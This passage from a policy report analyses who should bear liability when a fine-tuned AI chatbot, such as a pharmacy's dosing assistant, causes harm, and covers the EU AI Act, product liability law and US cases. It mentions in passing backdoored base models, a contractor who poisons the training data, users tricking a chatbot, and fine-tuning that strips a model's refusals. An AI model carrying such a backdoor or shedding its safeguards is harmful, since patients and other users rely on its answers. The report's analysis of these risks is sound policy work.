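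Responsibility is hard to divide because people can control something without understanding it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, draw on earlier legal work which holds that an accountable party needs knowledge and control at the same time. They argue that no single company has a complete picture. The model's maker knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the companies that adapt it know the use but are often smaller and less skilled. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) borrows Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" to describe a related problem, that companies can see little of the supply chain beyond the firms they have contracts with. The pharmacy's provider, for instance, has probably never heard of the contractor.

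Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the business that uses the AI, but also hold its suppliers responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. That is sensible, though a court would still have to work out what to do when these factors conflict.

A more serious problem is that companies partly choose how much they know and control. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that monitors thoroughly acquires a duty to intervene. Similarly, a provider could let customers download their finished models and then argue that it no longer controls them. The principle could be extended to count control that a company could reasonably have kept, but deciding what is reasonable involves the cost of keeping it, so the principle would have to be supplemented by a theory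 of costs.

### Responsibility follows profit

One principle is that those who profit from an activity should pay for the harm it does, even if they took every reasonable precaution. A company that sells fine-tuning or runs a chatbot earns money while exposing other people to some risk, and it seems unfair for the company to keep the earnings while a stranger bears the injury. The company can also spread the loss by raising its prices slightly, whereas the same loss might ruin the injured person.

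This is mainly a principle about compensation, and it is most useful when nobody who deserves blame can pay. It also affects how much risky activity companies undertake. A chain that pays only for its own carelessness can ignore the accidents that happen despite its care. If it had to pay for those too, it might decide that automating answers to questions about children's doses wasn't worth the savings on staff.

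But profit is a poor measure of how much a party contributed to the danger. At OpenAI's 2024 price, the pharmacy's training job would have brought in about $7.50. A company that gives away an open-weight model may earn nothing from a fraudster who downloads it, yet still make the fraud much easier.

Another objection concerns justice. Fletcher, in the *Harvard Law Review*, objected to theories that turn tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, into a form of accident insurance or a way of moving costs to whoever would feel them least. He thought tort law should determine a just distribution of losses. By that standard, a cloud company's wealth alone doesn't make it just to hold the company liable.

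### Responsibility falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi is the best-known advocate of placing accident costs on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The law's aim, as Harris (1992) states it, should be to minimise the total cost of accidents and their prevention. People take more precautions when they would otherwise have to pay for the accident, so the law can keep the total low by making the cheapest cost avoider pay.

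The principle can give harsh results. A woman who has missed a tablet can read the packet for free, so she may be the cheapest avoider of a wrong dose, even though the chain's chatbot invited her question. Fletcher's objection applies here too, since someone who could have prevented a harm cheaply has not necessarily done wrong.

Courts may also be unable to work out who the cheapest avoider is. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarizes Professor Rizzo's argument that technological change and the lack of an objective measure of social cost make the search an illusion. The cost of preventing a fine-tuning accident has indeed changed quickly. Rizzo prefers strict liability, under which a party pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. That would spare courts some difficult estimates, but where a provider, a developer and a contractor all contributed to the harm, someone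 still has to decide which of them is strictly liable.

### Four cases

The table shows where each principle would place responsibility in four cases.

| Case | Intent | Control | Profit | Cheapest prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious developer | Developer | Developer, and the provider while it hosts the model | Developer, and the provider to the extent of its fee | Provider, since the developer won't prevent it |
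| Careless developer | Nobody, unless negligence counts as a kind of intent | Developer for its data and testing, provider for the training process | Developer and provider | Often both |
| Poisoned developer | The contractor and whoever bribed him | The contractor, and the developer that could have checked his work | The party that paid the bribe, and the developer | Developer, if a pharmacist can recognise the bad examples |
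| Abusive end user | End user | End user for the misuse, developer for the weakness | Developer, and the end user if he gains | Usually the developer, which can repair the weakness for everybody |

The principles conflict most sharply over the malicious developer. He is plainly responsible if responsibility depends on intent, but the provider is responsible if it depends on cost, because a fraudster will not take precautions against his own fraud. Both answers are acceptable if the first is about blame and the second about prevention. A provider that fails to screen its customers has failed in its own duty, but the fraudster is no less guilty.

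When an end user abuses the chatbot, responsibility depends largely on who is harmed. Users who trick the chatbot and harm only themselves have a weak claim to compensation. Anyone else they harm has a good claim against them, and perhaps also against the companies in the chain if those companies could have fixed the weakness cheaply.

Intent therefore seems the best guide to blame, and profit is most useful for deciding who pays when the guilty party can't. Cost matters most in assigning the duty to prevent harm, provided that the party given that duty has the control it needs. Using cost also helps because it allows some arithmetic.

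### How much care each party owes

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A party should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause. Few precautions remove a danger completely, so it is more exact to compare B with the fall in expected harm, (P₀ − P₁) × L, where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities without and with the precaution.

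Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, which is an expected harm of $200,000 a year. The chain can spend $20,000 to have a pharmacist read the training file and test the finished model, which cuts the chance to 0.5% and the expected harm to $50,000. The check reduces expected harm by $150,000 a year, far more than it costs, so the chain is negligent if it skips the check.

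Suppose the provider can screen training files and finished models for $150,000 a year, and that this halves the remaining risk. For this chain, the risk falls from 0.5% to 0.25%, which saves $25,000 in expected losses. If the chain were the provider's only customer, the screening would cost six times what it saved, and the provider would not owe it. If the provider has 1,000 such customers, the same screening saves $25 million.

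The table gives the yearly totals for all 1,000 customers, assuming that screening also halves the risk where developers make no checks.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200 million | $200 million |
| Provider's screening only | $0.15 million | $100 million | $100.15 million |
| Developers' checks only | $20 million | $50 million | $70 million |
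| Both | $20.15 million | $25 million | $45.15 million |

The total cost here is lowest when both the provider and the developer act. A court that had to choose a single cheapest avoider might well make the mistake of choosing only the provider, because the provider prevents far more harm per dollar. But the provider's screening doesn't excuse the developer from acting. Once screening has halved the chance of harm to 1%, a $20,000 check by the developer still saves $75,000.

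These figures are invented, and the conclusions depend on them. If the chance of a loss were below about 0.27% instead of 2%, the chain's check would cost more than it saved, and no one can estimate such small chances with much confidence. The provider's duty also depends on the $150,000 being a fixed cost, which would be roughly true of an automatic scan. If staff had to examine every job, at $30,000 per job, the screening would not be worthwhile however many customers the provider had.

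Even when both sides take all the care they owe, $25 million of expected harm remains each year. If companies pay only for negligence, the injured patients bear that loss. The Hand test doesn't show whether this is fair. It also requires someone to assign a dollar value to a child's injury.

### When the developer means harm

The calculation assumes that the developer wants to avoid the loss, but a fraudster doesn't. He may skip the $20,000 check or forge the record of it, so requiring the check saves nothing. The threat of having to pay also works poorly, because he may use a false name and move the money before anybody sues him. No comparison of costs could justify the fraud itself, because he has a duty not to commit it and his profit doesn't count as a benefit to weigh against his victims' losses.

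The test still applies to the provider, however, with different numbers. If one of its 1,000 customers is a fraudster with an even chance of causing a $10 million loss, the expected harm is $5 million. Screening that costs $150,000 is worthwhile if it removes more than 3% of that harm, so the provider would have a duty to screen even if determined attackers usually got through. The provider should add the cost of false alarms to the $150,000.

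A common rule for all providers is easier to justify than a duty that each company works out for itself. A single provider may object that a fraudster it turns away will go elsewhere, as in the argument about open-weight models. If all providers turn him away, that prevents harm unless he can do as well with a model on his own machine.

### How a rule for one company changes what another does

The Hand test assumes the risk is fixed, but companies adjust their behavior to each other's duties. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines this with a mathematical model of two firms. One firm makes a general-purpose model and corresponds to a provider that makes its own model. The other fine-tunes that model for a particular use and corresponds to a developer.

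The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The firms then agree on how to split the revenue. Next, the provider builds the model to a safety level β₀. Finally, the developer raises this to β₁ and the product goes on sale. Either firm can withdraw, in which case neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, and each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. Their profits are

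provider: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

developer: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where δ is the provider's share of the revenue, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. The table uses the values in Laufer and colleagues' own example, with r and both costs equal to 1, and splits the revenue equally.

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the developer only | Minimum of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the developer |
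|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the provider | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Provider's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.250 |

With no rule, the provider has a reason to invest. If it added nothing, the developer would still add only 0.25, and the provider's share of the smaller revenue would be 0.125. A minimum of 0.49 for the developer removes that reason, because the provider can add nothing and know that the developer must make up the whole amount to sell the product. The developer still earns a small profit, so it stays in the market, and the product is slightly less safe than it would be without any rule.

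The loss in this example is tiny, but it can be larger. With the same values, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 would lower it by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every fixed division of the revenue in which neither firm takes everything, some weak rule on the developer lowers safety. In their example, such a rule also lowers safety when the firms choose the split that maximises their joint profit.

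The right-hand column shows the more hopeful result. Both firms would gain if both invested more, but neither can trust the other to do it. Once the revenue split is fixed, the developer does better by cutting its investment at the last moment. Rules that bind both firms remove the temptation to cut back, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

The harmful effect depends on several assumptions. The rule has to be weak, with a minimum just below the level the firms would have reached anyway. It must apply to the developer alone, and the firms must agree on the split before either invests. The proof assumes costs that rise with the square of the investment, although Laufer and colleagues expect it to work for higher powers too. Most importantly, revenue has to rise with safety, and the provider has to receive a share of it. This last assumption fits an honest market in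 which customers can recognise a safe product. It fits less well when a provider charges by the token and patients can't tell whether anyone tested the chatbot, and it doesn't fit a fraudster, who makes money from the harm.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different result with a model in which one provider sells to several competing firms, which bear the costs of accidents. Each firm adds to the provider's safety work until safety reaches the level that suits its own business. In this model, a safety minimum for those firms never lowers investment and can lead the provider to invest more. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simplified cost function and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining over fees.

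Tsoy's model also supports the point about 1,000 customers, because every firm benefits from the provider's safety work and the return on that work grows with the number of firms. The provider may still invest too little, because the fees it negotiates don't capture the full benefit. The model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement.

Neither model has been tested against the behaviour of real companies. Together they give a regulator reason to be wary of a weak rule aimed only at developers, but they don't show that such a rule would usually do harm. In both models, a provider's spending depends on what its customers must do, so it is risky to set the duties of providers and customers separately. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) attributes this to the fact that the provider and the developer create a fine-tuned model together, using the provider's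 machines and the developer's data.

### Whom to regulate

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three policies for the European Union and the United Kingdom. It calls the maker of the base model the upstream developer and anyone who modifies the model a downstream developer. Here, these are the provider and the developer, respectively.

The first policy is to regulate developers directly. If a company made a model dangerous, a regulator could then act without waiting for the provider, and honest developers would know what was expected of them. But there are many developers. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which allows fine-tuning, grew from just over 1,000 client organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Regulators would struggle to supervise so many, small firms might leave the market, and some developers have too little access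 to the model to find or repair its faults. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an Ada Lovelace Institute explainer, Brown (2023) similarly argued that firms that deal directly with customers, perhaps small British businesses, may lack the power, access or capability to address every risk.

The second policy is to make providers reduce the risks of modification, for example by checking customers' identities, monitoring use and restricting some kinds of fine-tuning. This involves fewer companies, and many of them already take such steps. But the regulator might have no power over a developer who got around the controls, and a provider could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning it was not allowed to do itself. Cautious providers might also ban useful modifications or keep customers' conversations for too long. Few of the controls work on open-weight models.

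The third policy is to pass no new rules, but to clarify how tort law applies and publish voluntary guidance. Investors have argued for relying on existing law. The venture capital firm a16z, which has a stake in AI companies, stresses in *a guide to crafting a liability regime* that people who use AI for fraud or act negligently with it are already liable. Tort law can also deal with harms that no legislator foresaw, but it develops slowly, and an injured patient will find it hard to prove what went wrong inside a model. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that for the most advanced models, liability after the event is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, and that developers should face outside checks in advance.

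Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance now for both model providers and the developers who modify their models. Regulations on providers should require them to consider how customers might modify a model and to add safeguards where feasible. Governments should meanwhile track the harm that modified models do, and regulate developers only if the other measures prove insufficient. Verifiable cases of such harm were scarce when Williams and colleagues wrote.

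They also sketch possible versions of those later duties. A developer would fall under the rules only if the base model was already regulated and the developer had knowingly and significantly weakened its safeguards, or had other reasons to think the risk might be unacceptable. It would then have to register and show that the modified model was safe enough.

This plan fits most of the evidence on fine-tuning, because one provider can protect many customers at once. It is weakest for the pharmacy chain that damages its model without noticing. The chain has not knowingly altered anything, so it would escape the later duties unless somebody had warned it, and the plan therefore depends heavily on providers giving clear warnings. A criminal would not register, but the authorities could prove failure to register more easily than fraud.

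### Fine-tuning as a reshaping of the model

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, would put more emphasis on the developer's responsibility. Zhang argues that a developer who fine-tunes a model changes what it will do, what risks it carries and which purposes it suits, but that the law tends to treat fine-tuning as an ordinary use of the model, like typing a question into it. Zhang calls this change "capability reconfiguration" and proposes a separate liability for it.

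The proposal has five parts. Liability would depend on who could control the model's capabilities. The duty of care would last for the whole life of the fine-tuned model, so the pharmacy would have to keep monitoring its chatbot after launch. Training data would have separate rules. If a model gained abilities, the test would be whether the developer should have foreseen them, even if it didn't. Finally, developers would have to disclose risks and keep records.

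Zhang also lists four dangers that fine-tuning creates. Biases in the base model and the new data can add up. New abilities can spread beyond the intended task. The model may not suit the setting where people use it. And liability can become so divided among the companies that none clearly bears it.

The research on fine-tuning gives this view mixed support. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming, which looks very much like a reshaping of the model. But the Stanford researchers inferred that fine-tuning on harmful examples had mostly released abilities that the base model already had. If so, holding only the developer liable would place too little responsibility on the company that built those abilities.

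Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, treat every answer as the joint product of the original maker and the customiser. They propose keeping a copy of the base model so that investigators can put the same question to both versions. If only the fine-tuned version gives a harmful answer, the fault probably lies with the customisation, unless the maker failed to warn of a known limitation. Duties would grow with the extent of the changes and with the likelihood and severity of the harm.

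This test would often help the pharmacy and its provider settle a dispute, but it has gaps. It could not clear the pharmacy of blame for a backdoor in the base model unless the investigators knew the cue. It would also wrongly implicate the pharmacy's staff if the contractor had planted the fault. And it requires the base model to remain available, which is a problem when companies retire models as quickly as OpenAI does.

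### The cost to innovation

Every duty costs money, and much of the cost falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues note that regulation often burdens small companies disproportionately, and that AI start-ups made up about half of the new technology companies valued at over $1 billion in 2024. If small companies give up, large ones face less competition. Buytaert fears that rules only the biggest AI companies can satisfy would protect those companies without necessarily making anybody safer. In Tsoy's model, very strict rules can drive the provider out of the market.

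The objection is strongest against making providers pay for everything their customers' models do. In the earlier example, $25,000 of expected harm per customer remains each year after everyone has taken care. To cover it, a provider would have to add about that much to the yearly bill of a customer whose training job cost $7.50. Many useful products would never appear, perhaps including a chatbot that gives sound advice when no pharmacist is available. A provider might also refuse all medical customers because it can't tell which ones are careful.

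However, the $25,000 cost exists with or without the rule. If neither the provider nor the developer pays it, the patients will. A product may not be worth having if it can survive only by making strangers bear the cost of the injuries it causes. The objection is more persuasive when a rule adds expense without reducing harm, such as by requiring a harmless chatbot that gives opening hours to pass the same tests as one that discusses insulin.

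The Hand test already allows somewhat for a company's size. Suppose an independent pharmacy has so few customers that its worst likely loss is $500,000. With a 2% chance of that loss each year, its expected harm is $10,000 a year. The $20,000 check would reduce that by only $7,500, so the pharmacy would have no duty to run it. If its provider offered a standard safety test for $500 that removed a tenth of the risk, the pharmacy would have a duty to run that test instead. Hacker and Holweg take a similar approach to small companies, which would get simpler compliance procedures but remain liable for the harm they cause.

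## What laws and contracts require of each party

Few laws mention fine-tuning. If the pharmacy chain's chatbot hurt somebody, a court or regulator would mostly apply rules for AI models in general, for defective products or for careless conduct. Those rules don't always hold the same company responsible.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed of these laws, but it uses "provider" differently from this report. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The pharmacy chain can therefore be a provider under the Act even though it only rents a fine-tuning service. Below, "legal provider" has the Act's meaning, and "provider" still means the company that offers fine-tuning.

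### When fine-tuning makes a new model in EU law

The AI Act sets special duties for the legal provider of a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks. The provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, generally the most advanced models, must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

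The Act doesn't specify when a customer who modifies a model takes on these duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the customer becomes the legal provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough indicator of such a change is a modification that used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

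For many language models, the Commission accepts the estimate

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, counted again on every pass. If a developer retrains the whole model, P is the same for the original training and the modification, so it cancels out. The developer then crosses the line only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the model's maker did. One of the Commission's own examples is a small model trained on 36 trillion tokens, for which a developer would need more than 12 trillion.

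Developers who can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took use a fixed figure instead. The figure is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The table applies both figures to a model with 70 billion parameters.

| Training job | Tokens | Operations | Distance below a third of 10²⁵ | Distance below a third of 10²³ |
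|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy's 500 pairs, three passes | 300,000 | 1.26 × 10¹⁷ | About 26 million times | About 260,000 times |
| A much larger job | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | About 800,000 times | About 8,000 times |

To reach the higher figure, the developer would have to train this model on about 8 trillion tokens, which would cost roughly $200 million at OpenAI's 2024 price for GPT-4o.

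The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test, but expects more to do so. Its *General FAQ* says the high threshold is meant to spare most developers the burden. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

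The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of lost safety, since a job with only ten examples undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Because the threshold is only an indicator, the Commission could in principle treat such a job as a significant change in systemic risk. However, the guidelines give developers no practical way to predict when it would.

It can also be unclear who modified a model. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that when a developer fine-tunes through a provider's service, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding this. OpenAI keeps the weights of its customers' models, so even a huge training job on its service might count as OpenAI's own. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, further training by the original maker or on its behalf never creates a new model. Crusoe's customers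 can take the weights elsewhere, so it is easier to treat those customers as the modifiers.

A developer that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the developer must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

### The gap below the threshold

Nearly every fine-tuning job falls below the threshold, and neither the Act nor the guidelines make clear who must then keep the model's documentation up to date. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that this duty stays with the model's original maker, even though somebody else made the changes. This may not apply if the customer puts the modified model on the market under its own name.

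The Act doesn't oblige customers to report what they have changed, so Orrick advises makers to put that duty in their contracts. A contract could also require customers to supply documents, allow audits and cover any fine the maker receives because of their breach, and it could rule out some kinds of fine-tuning. Such terms are riskier for open-weight models, because a maker that restricts modification too much can lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models. However, the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions for safety.

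The guidelines are also unclear on whether a developer must add up a series of small modifications. Orrick recommends keeping a running total. A pharmacy that repeated its 300,000-token job every month would need about two million years to reach the higher figure, so the question matters only to companies that train on a very large scale.

### High-risk uses

A separate rule in the AI Act, Article 25, has no computing threshold and applies to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, rather than the models inside them. It makes a company the legal provider of a high-risk system if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with its latest changes.

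A company can take on heavy legal duties without training a model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a firm that connects to a general-purpose AI system and instructs it to rank job applicants. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the firm becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system. Another firm could fine-tune the same model on ten million tokens of advertising copy and have no such duties.

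The harder cases involve systems that are already high-risk. A change is more likely to be substantial if the legal provider didn't plan for it in the conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale. Schnurr considers a retailer that uses a recruitment system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it new kinds of data and adds video analysis, which together would probably be a substantial change. Routine retraining on another year of applications is a less clear case, even if it changes how the system treats different groups. Legal providers can reduce the uncertainty by describing future updates in the original assessment, which also gives them some influence over who must repeat it later.

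Schnurr's hospital example shows a weakness in this approach. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to warn staff when a patient's condition worsens. The second system adjusts its alarms according to the first system's risk scores. A planned update to the first system may not be a substantial modification, but it can make the alarms less reliable even if nobody has changed the second system.

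Whether the pharmacy's chatbot is high-risk under the AI Act depends mainly on its purpose. Giving advice on storing insulin probably doesn't make it high-risk. If the chain offered it as a tool for working out an individual patient's dose, it might be a medical device, and medical devices that need an outside assessment can be high-risk. Requiring the chatbot to pass dose questions to a pharmacist therefore has legal as well as medical value, provided the chatbot follows the rule. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk classification.

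As the legal provider of a high-risk system, the chain would have to manage its risks, document it and put it through the assessment. A chain that bought a finished system and used it as instructed would be a "deployer" under the Act, with lighter duties. It would have to assign competent staff to oversee the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it had reason to think the system was dangerous, it would have to stop using it and alert the supplier and the authorities.

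#### What changed in 2026

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a chain launched a dosing tool in 2027, it is unclear whether retraining the tool every month would count as a significant design change.

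The amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026 also require suppliers to give developers more help. When a customer becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system, the original legal provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing where relevant. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

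A related rule requires the legal provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it to agree in writing on the information and technical help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open-source. Companies that break either rule can be fined.

Some duties already apply. Since August 2, 2026, a company that puts a chatbot on the market has had to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Since December 2, the Act has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies may not put a system on the market if it is designed to make such images, or if it foreseeably makes them because it lacks reasonable safeguards. A company that only uses a system breaks the ban only if it uses the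 system for that purpose. A developer who carelessly fine-tuned an image model until its safeguards failed, and then sold access to it, could therefore break the law without intending the model to make such images.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it doesn't give an injured patient a claim for compensation. The EU's Product Liability Directive does. The patient has to show that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anybody was careless. The new version of the directive covers software, including AI.

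It applies to products that go on the market after December 8, 2026. If the chain launched the chatbot in the spring, the older rules cover it, but a substantial modification next year could legally make it a new product.

A defendant might argue that information, not a product, hurt the patient. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered the case of a reader injured by following an Austrian newspaper column, which said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The pharmacy could argue the same about a wrong dose. The patient would reply that the defect lay in software that generated dangerous answers, and the new directive makes software a product. Judges will have to decide which argument prevails.

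#### Who is liable

The pharmacy chain would probably be liable as the manufacturer, because it built the chatbot and offers it under its own name. The maker of the base model could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, but it has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the manufacturer's instructions. This defence could apply if the base model refused to discuss overdoses until the chain's training removed the refusal.

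The directive also covers companies that substantially modify someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it. Where product-safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or increases the danger. This test suits fine-tuning much better than one based on computation, because training on ten examples takes little computation but can increase the danger.

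A company that sells fine-tuning can hardly claim that it did not foresee modifications. Under the directive, a manufacturer's control also covers modifications it authorises others to make. A provider that accepts the chain's file, runs the training and hosts the result may therefore struggle to argue that the model had left its control. The maker of an open-weight model that someone fine-tuned on their own computer has a better argument, though a licence that permits modification could weaken it.

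If both the chain and the provider are liable, a patient with €100,000 in losses can claim the full amount from either company without working out how much of the loss each one caused. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other.

Sabotage by an outsider doesn't reduce what the companies owe the patient, so the chain would have to pay in full if the bribed contractor's supplement made someone ill. The injured person's own fault can reduce or remove the claim, so a man who spent an hour tricking the chatbot into tripling his dose might recover less or nothing.

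The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, explain that a court may presume a defect if a product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court may presume the defect, the causal link or both once the patient has shown that they are likely. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. A pharmacy that kept records of its training examples and tests would have evidence to give them, though some of it might not help its case.

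#### National laws

The directive takes effect through national laws, which EU countries must have in place by December 9, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. If a country misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and must rely on older national law.

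The German bill covers software however it is supplied or used, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New German Product Liability Regime*, so the chain could not avoid its rules by running its chatbot in the cloud. heise online's *Update for liability law* describes an exception for open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity. This would protect a hobbyist who published a fine-tuned model, but not a pharmacy that used it to serve customers.

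National laws will also differ on dangers that nobody could have discovered. Most of the countries that Freeman and colleagues reviewed do not hold a manufacturer liable if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but Finland's draft does. If fine-tuning turns out to have another effect as unexpected as emergent misalignment, a patient harmed by it would be compensated in Finland but might not be in Sweden.

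The directive lets a manufacturer agree in advance not to recover its losses from a very small or small company that made a software component. The German and Slovak drafts leave this rule out, and the German government considers it unnecessary because ordinary contract law can cover such agreements. An agreement of this kind doesn't affect the patient's claim, because it concerns only what the companies owe each other.

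### American negligence and product liability law

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so an injured patient would normally sue under state law. To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that a company owed them a duty of reasonable care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. By inviting customers to ask about medicines, the chain clearly takes on some duty of care to them. It is less certain that a provider owes a duty to patients it knows nothing about, although published warnings that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards make it harder for the provider to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

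A company can't expect to avoid liability by blaming its chatbot. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. "Modified" covers fine-tuning, so the law applies to the pharmacy as well as the model's maker. Neither is automatically liable, because each can still argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

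Suppliers can sometimes be sued directly for what their customers do with AI. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a claim proceed that a company selling AI tools for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling concerns discrimination in hiring, and a court would have to extend it somewhat to cover a provider that only runs a training job for a customer such as a pharmacy.

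#### The claim against Google

Product liability may be a better way to hold the provider liable, but American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. The most relevant case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a Florida mother brought after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies and also Google, partly as a component maker, alleging that Google had helped build Character.AI's underlying technology into the product.

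In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed, and she let the component claim against Google proceed. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with the mother and several other families. No jury heard the evidence, so the case shows only that such a claim can survive an early challenge.

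American law usually holds the maker of a component liable if the component is itself defective, or if the maker takes a substantial part in building it into a product and this makes the product defective. A company that publishes an open-weight model and has no contact with the pharmacy does little to integrate it. A provider does far more if it trains the customised model on its own machines, tests it and then runs it. The provider could argue that the training was automatic and that the pharmacy chose every example. Because *Garcia* settled, it won't resolve the issue.

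Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The complaint follows several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. It doesn't centre on fine-tuning, but a ruling on what safeguards a model's maker owes the public would probably influence later cases that do.

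### American statutes and proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. It counts the original training together with any later fine-tuning by the developer, whereas the EU compares the modification with the original. On one literal reading, anyone who fine-tunes a model already above the threshold has trained a covered model. It seems more natural to count only a single company's computation, which would leave a small customer far below the threshold. The ten-million-token job described above is about 24 million times too small to reach it.

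Under California's law, companies above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and they must report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. A large pharmacy chain might well have that much revenue, but the law mainly addresses catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, rather than a wrong dose for one patient. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also focuses on the largest developers and, as amended, largely follows California's law.

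The AI LEAD Act, introduced in Congress in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue the makers of AI systems for defective design or failure to warn. A company that substantially modified a system could be liable as if it were the maker. The RISE Act, proposed the same year, would protect makers from some lawsuits when professionals use their systems, provided the makers publish enough technical information. That protection would more likely cover a tool for pharmacists than a chatbot that answers patients directly. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first.

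### Chinese rules on training data

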